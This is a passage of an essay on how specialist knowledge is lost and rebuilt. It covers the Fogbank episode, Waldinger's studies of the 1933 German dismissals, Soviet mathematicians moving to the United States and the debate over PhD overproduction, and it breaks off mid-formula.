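In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons could partly be uninvented, contrary to a common claim. They interviewed weapons designers and found that the work depended on tacit knowledge, including a sense of when to trust a computer's predictions. Designers developed that judgment by working with experienced colleagues and seeing how their designs performed in test explosions. The United States stopped such tests in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi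 argued that if governments also stopped training designers, the knowledge would gradually disappear, and anyone who wanted the bomb would partly have to reinvent it.

The history of the first atomic bombs suggests that having the design, or even people who had worked on it, didn't make building one quick. The Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the design from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but did not test its copy until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, yet took from early 1947 to late 1952 to build its own bomb.

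These dates are weaker evidence than they look, because a bomb also needs plutonium, and both countries had to build reactors to make it. Even with perfect instructions, the work would have taken years. A country starting again would also know that a bomb is possible. The argument is more convincing for modern warheads, which must meet exact specifications, than for a crude bomb.

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some U.S. nuclear warheads. Outside experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid, that sits between the two stages of a thermonuclear weapon, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The United States closed the plant that made it after finishing the last W76 warhead in 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, decided to make more Fogbank to extend the life of the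 W76. By then, most of the people who had worked on the original process were no longer available.

The NNSA reconstructed the process from historical records and built a new plant. The new Fogbank was purer than the original, but according to TWZ's summary of a 2009 journal article from the Los Alamos laboratory, the material needed one of the old impurities to work properly in the warhead. The NNSA had to change the process to put the impurity back, and it did not approve the new process until 2008.

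The original workers could make good Fogbank by following the same routine, without knowing that the impurity mattered. Because nobody had noticed its importance, archives couldn't have recorded it, and interviews with retired workers might not have revealed it either. Continuous production would have preserved the knowledge without anyone having to put it into words.

GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the NNSA had spent $69 million on problems with Fogbank production. The first refurbished W76 came in September 2008, a year late, and the delay caused logistical difficulties for the Navy. But the auditors also blamed management, because the NNSA had not effectively carried out its own plan to reduce the risk of such problems. The Arms Control Association, drawing on the same audit, pointed to an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety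 procedures and poor oversight.

Some groups had political reasons to favour one explanation or the other. Supporters of new warheads had cited lost materials and skills as a reason to replace the old designs. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, replied in *Curating the Stockpile* that the government had only needed to put some emphasis on restarting production. Better management would probably have saved time and money, but somebody would still have had to discover the role of the impurity. Only part of the eight years went on relearning the process, because the NNSA also needed a plant that met modern safety standards.

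Archives can hold much practical detail. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes from Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium cores for warheads from 1952 to 1989. They contain laboratory notebooks, technical drawings and welding procedures. Mathematicians seldom leave such full records of how they worked. The experience with Fogbank suggests that even the Rocky Flats records may lack something important, and that nobody will find out what until they try to make the cores again.

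### Causes, warning signs and recovery

| | Why newcomers stopped coming | Early warning | Recovery | What written records saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant theory | Few research students, and the main problem solved | Specialists without successors | About 70 years from Hilbert's 1893 paper to Mumford's book | Theorems and methods that people in neighbouring subjects could reuse |
| Foliations | Hard papers and little credit left to win | Advice to students to stay away | Partial about 20 years later | The main theorems, but little of the background |
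| Finite simple groups | A finished theorem with a very long proof | Ageing experts and a known gap | More than 40 years for an unfinished second proof; 24 days for the computer-checked one | Nearly the whole argument, including its mistakes |
| Fogbank | Production ended | Staff leaving with no plan to restart | Eight years, with $69 million spent on production problems | Enough to make the wrong material at first |

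In the three mathematical cases, the decline began around the time of a major success. Hilbert solved the central problem of invariant theory, Thurston was proving one major theorem after another, and Gorenstein announced that the classification was complete. As in the hollowing-out calculation, counting newcomers would have revealed the decline earlier than looking at the best results, but it couldn't have shown whether students had good reasons to stay away.

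The recovery times aren't comparable measures of difficulty. Nobody spent 70 years trying to revive invariant theory, whereas the NNSA was working against a deadline, and Axiom's 24 days came after decades of work by group theorists and years of work on Lean. Mathematicians who try to recover a forgotten way of thinking also have no test of whether they have succeeded, whereas the NNSA could check its Fogbank against the warhead's requirements and Lean could reject a faulty step in the proof of the classification.

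In all four cases, useful knowledge survived, and the people who recovered it could draw on a large surrounding profession. Mumford knew algebraic geometry, Axiom could phone the group theorists, and the NNSA could hire chemists. The cases therefore don't show that a field needs a minimum number of practitioners to survive. They also can't rule out a minimum for mathematics as a whole, because nobody has had to rebuild one of its specialities after the neighbouring ones had disappeared too.

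We also can't estimate from these four cases how often specialities die out for good. They became known because somebody later revived the subject, regretted its decline or needed what had been lost. Historians probably wouldn't have written about a speciality that disappeared without anyone wanting it back.

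## What sudden losses and arrivals of scientists show

Economists have studied several events that suddenly removed or added scientists for reasons unrelated to the scientists' research. These natural experiments avoid the problem of choosing cases by how they turned out.

German mathematics between 1923 and 1938 shows why such events are useful evidence. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) reports that 25% of students who earned a PhD in one of the ten best departments later became full professors, compared with 12% of those from other departments. Better professors may have produced better mathematicians, but outstanding students also often moved to Göttingen or Berlin to work with famous people, and many of them would have done well anywhere.

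A sudden loss of professors in some departments but not others gets around this problem. The effect of the loss is estimated as

(change among students in affected departments) − (change among students in unaffected departments)

Lasting differences between departments cancel out, as do events that affected the whole country at once. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. It also assumes that the event did not affect the second group, which is doubtful when the two groups compete for the same jobs.

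### The students left behind in Nazi Germany

On 7 April 1933, the new Nazi government passed a law to remove civil servants who had a Jewish parent or grandparent or whom it considered politically unreliable. Most German professors were civil servants. By the end of 1934, 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors (counting everyone with the right to lecture) had lost their posts. These 18% had written papers that received 47% of the citations to the group's work from the previous eight years. Fifteen of the 33 departments lost nobody, but Berlin lost five of its 13 professors and Göttingen lost ten of its 17. When the education minister asked David Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics in Göttingen was doing without its Jewish influence, Hilbert replied that there was really no mathematics there any more.

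Waldinger followed 690 people who completed a mathematics doctorate in Germany between 1923 and 1938, some of them into the 1980s. He measured a department's quality by the average number of citations to its professors' earlier papers, so the measure changed only when somebody left or arrived. The table shows the estimated effect on a student of a one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality.

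| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of a better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the thesis in a leading journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Wrote at least one paper that somebody cited | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and several details make them credible. In ten of the 18 departments with dismissals, the average quality of the faculty rose, because the professors who left had fewer citations than those who stayed. This helps to separate the effect of losing good teachers from the effect of the purge's upheaval. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated immediately, so they could hardly have kept supervising their students unofficially. Jewish students were also persecuted, but excluding them from the analysis did not change the results.

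The figure for full professors is harder to interpret, because a country has only so many professorships. Suppose two departments each produce ten graduates a year, who compete for four posts, and each department's graduates normally get two. After a purge in one department, its graduates get one post and the other department's graduates get three. One group's success rate has fallen by 10 percentage points and the other's has risen by 10, so comparing them gives an effect of 20 points, even though the country still has four new professors. The real estimate could partly reflect posts moving between groups in this way. Citations and journal articles are less rigidly limited, so they are better evidence that the students had become weaker mathematicians.

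Students in this period changed universities about once on average. If some of the best students avoided departments that had lost scientists after 1933, part of the estimated effect would come from their choices rather than from poorer teaching.

Waldinger's study also measured the quality of professors rather than their number. He held the ratio of students to professors constant. A department that lost half its professors at random would, on average, keep the same quality score. The results are therefore strong evidence that it matters who trains the next generation, but much weaker evidence about how many teachers a country needs.

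### Colleagues and bombed buildings

Established professors seem to have coped much better than students. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger 2012) used the same dismissals to study physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts. Those who lost local colleagues published no less than those who didn't, even when the colleagues were very distinguished. An earlier version (Waldinger 2009) counted only colleagues in the same speciality, such as other theoretical physicists, and still found no effect.

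Losing a co-author, by contrast, cut an average scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, but only if the two had written something together in the previous four years. Mathematicians wrote so few joint papers that Waldinger couldn't run the same test on them.

One abstract of *Peer Effects in Science* offers the plausible explanation that doctoral students, unlike professors, don't yet belong to a professional network outside the university. A professor in a ruined department can still write to people elsewhere. The difference between students and professors also fits the idea that students pick up tacit knowledge mostly from people nearby.

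Waldinger checked for changes in funding and incentives, such as better prospects of promotion, that might have made up for the loss of colleagues among the professors who stayed. He concluded that these changes were unlikely to explain the result.

Germany still lost whatever the dismissed scientists would have written there. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects of dismissing scientists and of bombing universities in the Second World War. A 10% loss of human capital, meaning scientists and their skills, reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted into the long term. A 10% loss of physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect faded. Losing star scientists did much more damage than losing others, because stars attract other successful scientists.

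Some of the fourfold difference probably reflects whom the government dismissed. The dismissed mathematicians had, on average, four times as many citations as the professors who stayed, so losing a tenth of the staff at random would have been a smaller loss. If Göttingen could no longer attract good people, some of them presumably worked elsewhere, so a permanent loss for one university could be a gain for another.

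### Soviet mathematicians arrive in America

Sixty years later, American mathematics suddenly gained many Soviet experts. For decades, the Soviet authorities had opened mathematicians' foreign mail and required them to get permission to publish abroad, and the two countries had come to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 times as many papers on integral equations as Americans did, but only 6% as many on statistics.

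After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its 12,224 active mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States, according to *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012). The United States already had 29,392 active mathematicians, so the newcomers added only about 1%. But they averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with seven for the Americans. They came to write about 12% of American papers in the ten fields most characteristic of Soviet mathematics, and less than 4% in the ten most characteristic of American mathematics.

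The newcomers brought ideas that Americans wanted. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Nicolai Reshetikhin, who had just arrived from the Soviet Union, knew of a large body of Soviet work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. Even for Soviet papers from before 1990, the share was about 40% higher than the earlier trend implied, although English translations of Soviet journals had often been available for years. Many Americans seem to have started using this work only once they could talk to people who knew it.

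The First World War interrupted international scientific cooperation. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. They concluded that the interruption reduced the production of basic science.

If new ideas had been the main effect of the Soviet arrivals, Americans in Soviet-style fields should have gained the most. Borjas and Doran tested this by measuring how closely each American's earlier work matched Soviet interests. In one of their measures, *a*ⱼ is the share of the American's papers in field *j*, *s*ⱼ is the share of all Soviet papers in that field, and the overlap is

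*D* = 1 − ½ Σ |*a*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ|

where the sum runs over 63 fields. Take someone who wrote half of their papers in one field and half in another, when 20% and 10% of Soviet papers were in those fields and the other 70% were elsewhere. The differences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, which add up to 1.4, so *D* is 0.3. Someone with exactly the Soviet mix of fields would score 1.

Americans with more overlap did worse after 1992. Another measure of overlap is the correlation between the two sets of shares. Someone whose fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly (a correlation of 1) lost 0.13 papers a year relative to someone whose fields were unrelated to it (a correlation of 0). That comes to 2.2 papers over 17 years, about a third of what an average American published in that time. Hardly anyone overlapped perfectly, so Borjas and Doran are mistaken to describe this as the loss to the average American.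 The average American adviser in their data had a correlation of 0.09, which would imply a loss of 0.2 papers, or 3%.

Soviet-style subjects might have become less popular after the Cold War anyway. Borjas and Doran checked for this by allowing each field to have its own good and bad years, and the results hardly changed.

The effect on top papers is less clear than the effect on papers in general. Among the quarter of Americans with the most overlap by correlation, the expected number of papers in the most cited 10% fell by about 18%, and the number in the top 5% fell by about 15%. The estimated fall for the top 1% is about 11%, which is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré had neither a decline nor an increase in the top 5%, but émigrés may have chosen to work with people who were already doing well.

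### Whether American mathematics grew

To find out what happened to the total, Borjas and Doran predicted each group's output for 1992 to 1999 from its publication record up to 1991. The groups in the table are based on the overlap measure *D*.

| | Papers a year, predicted | Papers a year, actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap | 5,062 | 4,015 | −1,047 |
| Americans in between | 3,519 | 3,607 | +87 |
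| Americans with the least overlap | 901 | 1,253 | +353 |
| All these Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 | −607 |
| Soviet émigrés in the United States | | 371 | +371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 | −236 |

The shortfall of 236 papers is within the margin of error. So is the result of a second method, which covered 1992 to 2008 and put the total 284 papers a year above the prediction. Citations were about 4% higher than predicted, but that estimate is also too uncertain to count as a gain. The country had gained some of the world's best mathematicians, but the measured output of the group as a whole barely changed.

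The predictions are rough. Americans with the least overlap published 39% more than predicted from their records, perhaps because departments and journals turned towards their subjects or because the method doesn't forecast well. The total also leaves out everyone who began publishing after 1989, including young mathematicians who learned from the émigrés or failed to get a job because of them.

Paper counts can't measure how important the lost papers would have been. A theorem stays true forever, and Borjas and Doran point out that a fairly dull one that nobody proved might have become the foundation for something better.

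### The limit set by fixed posts

Borjas and Doran think the total failed to grow because the number of jobs didn't. American departments that awarded PhDs had 6,008 full-time mathematicians with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. At the 82 highest-rated institutions, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Arthur Jaffe, who then chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American departments, and all 54 refused.

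If the number of posts is fixed, an experienced newcomer who gets one takes it from somebody else. People from eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13% of the faculty that American mathematics departments hired in 1991–92. Unemployment among new American PhDs reached 12% in 1991, and the American Mathematical Society attributed this partly to competition from recent immigrants.

Young mathematicians were harmed most. Among people who had published their first paper less than ten years earlier, perfect correlation with the Soviet pattern tripled the chance of giving up publishing in any one year, compared with no correlation. For those with longer careers, the effect by this measure was small and uncertain. Younger mathematicians were also about 10 percentage points more likely to move if their university later hired an émigré, while older ones were no more likely to move. But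 some of the young Americans may have left because they failed to get tenure, and émigrés then filled their vacancies.

Americans with high overlap were at least as far behind in 2000–2008 as in the 1990s, and usually further. Borjas and Doran say this is because people who drop out of research seldom get back in.

The arrivals also affected the next generation. Students advised by a Soviet émigré later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than students with an American adviser. But only 3% of students had an émigré adviser, so the average gain across all students was about 0.007 papers a year. Students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style subjects published less than before, and Borjas and Doran estimate that loss at 0.038 papers a year across all students. In a stricter analysis, which compares earlier and later students of the same adviser, the loss falls to about 0.016. That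 is still more than the gain, but the estimate behind it is fairly uncertain.

Other countries provide a partial check. Among the ten with the most mathematicians, those that took in more Soviet talent for their size tended to have larger losses among mathematicians in overlapping fields. So did those whose mathematicians published more in international journals, where they now competed with Soviet authors wherever those authors lived. These two factors accounted for about 80% of the variation in losses, but two factors can easily fit data from ten countries. Across 26 countries, they accounted for between 17% and 37%. India took in only eight émigrés, yet its mathematicians in overlapping fields lost nearly as much as American ones.

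The number of posts was probably not the only limit, since journals have limited space and the leading people in a field can read only so many papers. But the jobs data are enough to explain why the Soviet influx seems to conflict with Cole and Meyer's findings on physics, where the number of productive researchers rose and fell with hiring. Cole and Meyer studied a period when departments created posts and then cut them, whereas mathematics in the 1990s had more candidates for almost the same number of posts.

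A ministry that trains more scientists may therefore do little for research unless somebody also funds their work. Training far fewer could still harm research, though. The émigrés could fill American posts because the Soviet Union had already spent years training them.

### Rivals, co-authors and students

The Soviet Union's losses were much larger than the number of departures suggests. The 1,051 émigrés were 9% of its active mathematicians, but averages reported by Borjas and Doran imply that they had written about 15% of the papers published between 1978 and 1991 and received about a third of the citations. The citation figure probably exaggerates their share because it counts only citations made after 2000, when the émigrés were better known in the West. Borjas and Doran also counted people as émigrés only if they kept publishing after 1992.

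In *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), Borjas and Doran examined how this exodus affected those who stayed. They distinguished between losing somebody who worked on the same topics, somebody in the same place, and a co-author. Researchers on the same topics competed strongly, so departures left more room for those who remained. Losing a high-quality co-author harmed those who stayed. This harm agrees with Waldinger's result for German physicists and chemists, and it suggests that established researchers gain more from the few people they work with directly than from having many experts nearby.

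Students can be among those few people. In *Ethnic Complementarities after the Opening of China*, Borjas, Doran and Shen studied how American mathematics departments changed after China opened up in 1978 and began to send doctoral students abroad. The new students were more likely to choose advisers of Chinese heritage, so the paper compared those advisers with similar colleagues. Advisers who gained Chinese students became substantially more productive. But doctoral programmes hardly grew, so their colleagues supervised fewer students and published less, which almost exactly offset the advisers' gains.

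This casts some doubt on Zhang and colleagues' finding that mathematics professors with more funded students and postdocs published no more than others. That study compared different departments, whereas the opening of China is closer to an experiment because its timing had nothing to do with any American adviser's research. Professors who lost students seem to have produced less. Good students may have helped by working out details, bringing their own problems, or making their advisers think harder.

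The Chinese students went on to publish about as much as American students in the same years, and their work was about as good. The change therefore probably didn't make the next generation of mathematicians much better or worse, although it kept out some Americans who would otherwise have been part of it.

### When the top goes and the base stays

The death of a leading scientist removes one person and leaves everybody else in place. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% on average and did not recover. The drop was largest among co-authors who worked on similar ideas, and being in the same building mattered much less.

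In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin compared the fields of 452 star scientists who had died with similar fields whose stars were still alive. After a star died, the star's collaborators published much less in the field, but papers by people who had never worked with the star increased by about 8%. These papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Most of the newcomers came from outside the field, and they seem to have been reluctant to challenge its leader while that person was alive.

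Thurston had a similar effect on foliations, since other people stayed away while he worked on them. But newcomers didn't rush in after he moved on, perhaps partly because few mathematicians had the background to read his papers. In the life sciences, a great many researchers have laboratories and grants and can take up a neighbouring problem within a year or two.

The deaths are therefore evidence that a large field can replace an individual leader, and sometimes benefits from having to. They also suggest that a wide base is useful partly because it supplies people who can step in. They don't show what would happen if a field lost most of its leaders at once, as happened at Göttingen. They also don't show that the replacements were ordinary scientists, since some were probably leaders in the fields they came from.

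### Whether lost professors tell us about lost students

Germany also lost students in the 1930s. About 20,000 people entered its universities in the last intake before the summer of 1934, when the government introduced a quota of 15,000. Only 11,774 came that summer, so the quota made little difference. Graduates couldn't find work in the Depression, and the small generation born during the First World War was reaching university age. But this fall was nationwide, and Waldinger's method cancels out whatever the departments had in common, so the dismissals can't be used to measure how much the loss of students harmed German mathematics.

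The Soviet influx resembles a shrinking pipeline more closely, because it pushed young Americans out of research. But the experienced mathematicians who took their places were better on average, whereas nobody replaces the students lost when a university cuts its doctoral programme. The opening of China comes closest to a test of losing trainees, because some advisers ended up with fewer students. But other advisers in the same country had more, and the total hardly changed.

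Training fewer people can harm teaching in the way Waldinger found, but only slowly and indirectly. The professors Germany dismissed were 43 on average, and the median American finishing a mathematics PhD is 29, so a new graduate would take 14 years to reach that age. If a country cuts doctoral places today, current students keep their teachers, and any shortage of good advisers affects students who are now in primary school. That shortage would occur only if the cut excluded people who would have become unusually good professors, and if universities couldn't hire equally good ones from the remaining PhDs or from abroad. In 1933, German universities had no time to look for replacements, and their states were unwilling to pay a new professor's salary on top of a dismissed professor's pension, so most of the posts stayed empty for years.

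## The human-capital argument and the charge of overproduction

A country that trains more mathematicians than its universities can hire may still be spending its money well if the rest do useful work elsewhere. This is the human-capital argument for public support, which treats skill as something a country pays to build and uses later. Its best-known statement in mathematics is the David Report, a review of American research that the American Mathematical Society (1984) printed in its *Notices*. Critics answer that governments have several times paid to train scientists without enough jobs for them, and that the scientists themselves bore much of the loss.

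### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the claim that mathematical training is useful outside research. Thurston (1990), in *Mathematical Education*, listed dental technicians, bookkeepers, nurses and lawyers among the people who need some mathematics at work. *Renewing U.S. Mathematics*, the National Academies' 1990 sequel to the David Report, reported that about 525,000 people had earned a mathematical degree in the United States in the previous 40 years. Three-quarters of those still working had jobs in other fields. But in 1980 only about one in 20 mathematics degrees was a doctorate. These figures therefore support teaching mathematics to many undergraduates much more strongly than they support keeping some of them another six or seven years for a doctorate.

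People with doctorates do find other work. By 2024, companies were hiring nearly half of the new American PhDs who took a job other than a postdoc. *The Mathematical Sciences in 2025* (National Research Council, 2013) reports that a 1998 panel for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of mathematics, thought students were wrong to believe that mathematical jobs were scarce and poorly paid. High pay would show that employers want these people, but not how much the doctorate had added, because most people who can finish one would have earned well without it.

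The argument for a subsidy also needs benefits that reach people who don't pay for them, because a hedge fund that profits from a mathematician can pay for one itself. One of the David Report's examples is Norbert Wiener, whose research on gunnery in the Second World War led to methods for separating signals from noise. Oil companies later used those methods to interpret seismic surveys.

Suppose that training somebody costs $300,000, that an employer would gain $200,000 from it, and that others would gain another $200,000. The training is worth more than it costs, but no employer will pay for it. An employer also can't stop a trained worker from leaving for a rival. Romer (2001) reports in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* that economists' estimates of the total return on research and development cluster between 20% and 60% a year. That suggests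 large benefits to others, but the estimates cover research spending in general, so they don't show the return on training one more mathematics PhD.

The argument's other two premises are that mathematicians take a long time to develop and that a country can't recruit them at short notice, or conjure them up, as Park puts it. Edward David's committee estimated that about 15 years pass between a young mathematician's entry to the field and their best work, so a country that waits for a shortage before it starts training will be short of mathematicians for a long time. A rich country can sometimes recruit them quickly, as the Soviet arrivals of the 1990s showed, but only if another country has trained them and lets them leave. The 1998 panel thought American leadership was fragile because it depended so much on immigrants, and doubted that the country could recruit enough experts from abroad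 in future.

The long delay is part of the argument but also a problem for it, because a government that must start 15 years early has to guess how many mathematicians it will want.

### What the David Report found and asked for

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, set up the committee in 1981. David ran Exxon's research company and had been Richard Nixon's science adviser. About half of the 17 members were mathematicians or statisticians. The committee compared three subjects with similar numbers of researchers.

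| United States, 1980 | Chemistry | Physics | Mathematical sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral scientists in research | 9,800 | 9,200 | 9,100 |
| New PhDs a year | 1,500 | 800 | 800 |
| Faculty researchers with federal support | 3,300 | 3,300 | 2,300 |
| Research assistants on federal money | 3,700 | 2,900 | 200 |
| Postdocs on federal money | 2,500 | 1,200 | 50 |

Laboratory sciences need assistants in a way that mathematics doesn't, which explains some of the difference. But mathematics had also lost a third of its federal support, after inflation, between 1968 and 1973. The Department of Defense stopped paying for nearly all pure mathematics. The NSF's fellowships and traineeships for mathematics students fell from 1,179 in 1969 to 116 in 1974.

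Physicists and chemists made up for the lost fellowships by getting more research assistants on their grants. Mathematicians didn't press for the same, partly because they were extremely worried about an oversupply of PhDs. Universities wanted more teaching assistants anyway and had the money to pay them. By the time the universities' money ran short in the mid-1970s, NSF had no budget to support the students. Between 1968 and 1982, the number of US citizens earning mathematics doctorates each year fell from over 1,000 to under 500.

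American mathematics was still the best in the world. The David Report attributes this to a delay of 15 or 20 years, of the same kind as in the hollowing-out calculation. The committee admitted that it couldn't point to a decline in research, and asked how anyone would notice that an idea was missing if nobody had thought of it. This is a reasonable point, but it makes the diagnosis hard to refute, since the diagnosis fits both strong and weak results.

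The committee's central target was federal support for 2,600 established researchers. Among the comparison fields, mechanical engineering had the lowest rate of federal support, at 54%. The committee applied that rate to the 4,485 people in mathematics departments, which gave about 2,400. It multiplied this by 1.3 to include mathematicians in other departments, then subtracted 400 for young researchers, which left 2,700. One member also asked department heads how many of their unfunded colleagues were doing equally good work. Their answers implied a total of 2,600 to 2,900.

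Neither method measures how many researchers a country needs. The first copies the funding rate of other subjects, which may have been too high or too low. The second relies on people whose departments would have received the money. David told Physics Today's *NAS committee decries low Federal support for pure math* that the recommendations were more than a self-serving plea. The committee did include industrial managers, which supports him, but their backing doesn't show that matching the funding rate for engineers would produce the number of researchers the country needs.

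The committee then worked out how many students it would take to maintain the 2,600. If each had 20 to 25 highly productive years, the field would need 105 to 130 replacements a year. About 22% of the 800 new PhDs took jobs abroad, which left 625. So 17% to 21% of those 625 had to become first-rate researchers, which the committee thought a high success rate for mathematics. If universities had awarded only 400 doctorates, the required rate would have been 34% to 42%. Better selection could have made up some of the difference, but probably not all.

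The plan mainly aimed to treat students better. Each year, 1,000 students would begin thesis research, 800 would finish, 200 would get a two-year postdoc, 133 would get a grant as young investigators, and 100 would become senior investigators. Every thesis student would have 15 months and two earlier summers free of teaching. Annual federal spending would rise from $78 million to $180 million over five years. Nine out of ten thesis students would still not join the funded senior group, so the committee was counting on them to be useful elsewhere.

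### What followed, and a British sequel

Congress and the NSF responded, though only for a few years. By 1989 federal spending had reached about $130 million, up 34% after inflation. The number of graduate students with federal support rose by 61% and the number of postdocs by 42%. But the country still had only about 1,900 federally funded senior investigators, and the National Academies raised the target to $250 million a year. Clemmitt's *Mathematicians* quotes the 1990 report as finding "almost no progress" in supporting senior researchers.

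The report's supporters could claim some success with students. Universities awarded 698 mathematics doctorates in 1984 and 1,190 in 1995, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of NSF's Program of Grants for Vertical Integration of Research* (2009). Foreign students accounted for much of this 70% increase, and they would have come partly for reasons unrelated to the report. The NSF's budget for mathematics nearly doubled between 2000 and 2004, after the 1998 panel again warned that the field was in danger.

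In Britain, Bond's *The era of mathematics* (2018) examined how mathematics passes from universities to its users and recommended more investment. According to the London Mathematical Society, the review also called for at least 100 extra PhD places, and industries such as the life sciences had reported shortages of mathematical skills. Mathematicians' professional bodies then set up the Big Mathematics Initiative to carry out the recommendations (Council for the Mathematical Sciences, *The Big Mathematics Initiative*).

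The most striking figures in the British case are much weaker evidence for funding more doctorates than they look. According to *The Era of Mathematics*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the review's launch, the mathematical sciences contribute over £200 billion a year to the economy and return £588 for every pound spent on them. If both figures count the same benefits, the cost was about £340 million a year. The ratio compares that small sum with the output of a large part of the economy. Most of that output depends on mathematics that people already know, and would continue for years if research stopped tomorrow. Because the ratio is an average, a minister deciding whether to fund 100 more doctorates can't learn from it what those 100 people would add.

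The benefits also don't spread automatically. Crowley (1998), in *NSF Panel Calls for Stronger Linkages Between Creators and Users of Mathematics*, reported that the American panel worried academic mathematics would come to look like a purely scholarly pursuit. Both the panel and Bond wanted stronger links with users. If those links were weak, some of the benefit that justified the subsidy was not reaching anyone.

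### Forecasts that failed

In 1968 a National Academies report warned that the mathematical community would not grow fast enough to meet national needs. The number of new PhDs peaked at just under 1,300 in 1969–70, and the job market collapsed almost at once. According to the David Report, many young mathematicians had to find careers that made little use of their doctoral training. Their experience is direct evidence against the assumption that a trained mathematician will always be useful somewhere.

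The next forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. In 1979 a National Research Council report projected that universities' demand for new PhDs in science and engineering would fall by nearly half between 1978 and 1985, because there would be fewer people of college age. Instead, the number of students in mathematics courses rose by 60% between 1975 and 1983, as more of them took up engineering and computing. In 1982–83 American colleges filled 401 full-time mathematics posts with people who had no doctorate, although they would have preferred people with one.

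By the late 1980s, forecasters again expected shortages, and NSF analysts predicted that the country would be short 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2006. They took the number of science and engineering bachelor's degrees awarded each year in the mid-1980s, projected a decline as the young population shrank, and added up the yearly shortfalls from the mid-1980s level. They didn't estimate how many graduates employers would want. A congressional subcommittee criticized the study in 1992, when many scientists were struggling to find work.

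William Bowen and Julie Ann Sosa made a more careful forecast in *Prospects for Faculty in the Arts and Sciences* (1989). They estimated vacancies as well as candidates, and predicted 9,300 academic openings in mathematics and the physical sciences between 1997 and 2002, with fewer than 7,500 people to fill them. The National Academies used this forecast in 1990 to argue that universities would probably have to produce more mathematics PhDs.

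Universities did produce more PhDs, but the jobs didn't appear. American universities and colleges employed about 15,200 mathematics PhDs in both 1991 and 1999. From 1992 to 1999, universities awarded about 9,000 new doctorates. If 3% of the academics left each year, there were about 3,600 vacancies over that period, and Soviet émigrés were competing for them too. States cut college budgets in the 1990s, according to a report from the Joint Mathematics Meetings. Universities also lost the right to force professors to retire at 70 when Congress let it expire at the end of 1993. A forecaster in 1989 could hardly have predicted all of this, which is a good reason not to base 15-year training plans on such forecasts.

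Students responded slowly to the slump. The number of full-time graduate students in mathematics peaked at 14,248 in 1992 and fell by 21% over the next six years. The number of doctorates kept rising until 1995 and didn't reach its low point, 920, until 2002. Students who start a doctorate because jobs are plentiful finish together, after conditions have changed. This delay can produce booms and busts even if nobody publishes a forecast.

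Physics had a larger boom. The historian David Kaiser compares the growth in physics students after the Second World War to a speculative bubble. Politicians and journalists in the 1950s repeated claims that the Soviet Union was training two or three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States, but left out the caveats that came with the figures, such as how many of the Soviet graduates were engineers or had studied by correspondence. Federal money followed, and the number of physics PhDs grew rapidly. In 1971 the American Institute of Physics's job placement service had 1,053 registered job seekers and 53 jobs on offer. Within about a decade the annual number of new physics PhDs had roughly halved.

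Kaiser also found that the boom changed what students learned. As classes grew, instructors spent less time on what quantum mechanics means and assigned more calculations, which were easier to teach and mark in large numbers. Training more people can therefore narrow what each of them learns, unless the number of teachers grows too.

In *Falling Behind?* (2014), the demographer Michael Teitelbaum counted five rounds of alarm, boom and bust in American science since the Second World War. In each round, influential people warned of a shortage, the government increased funding, and more students entered science, only to find too few jobs when funding stopped growing. Congress, for example, doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003 and then let it stagnate. Teitelbaum found little evidence of a general shortage of scientists, though he accepted that some specialities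 had real shortages. His history is strong evidence against trusting such alarms, but weaker evidence that the extra scientists were a waste, because a person can have a disappointing career and still benefit other people.

### How many successors each professor trains

A glut doesn't require a bad forecast, because ordinary doctoral training produces one whenever universities stop growing. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, borrowed a measure from epidemiology, where the reproduction number is how many people one infected person infects. In their version, *R* is the number of PhDs an average professor trains in a career. If the number of posts is constant, each professor leaves one vacancy, so the share of PhDs who can become professors is

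1/*R*

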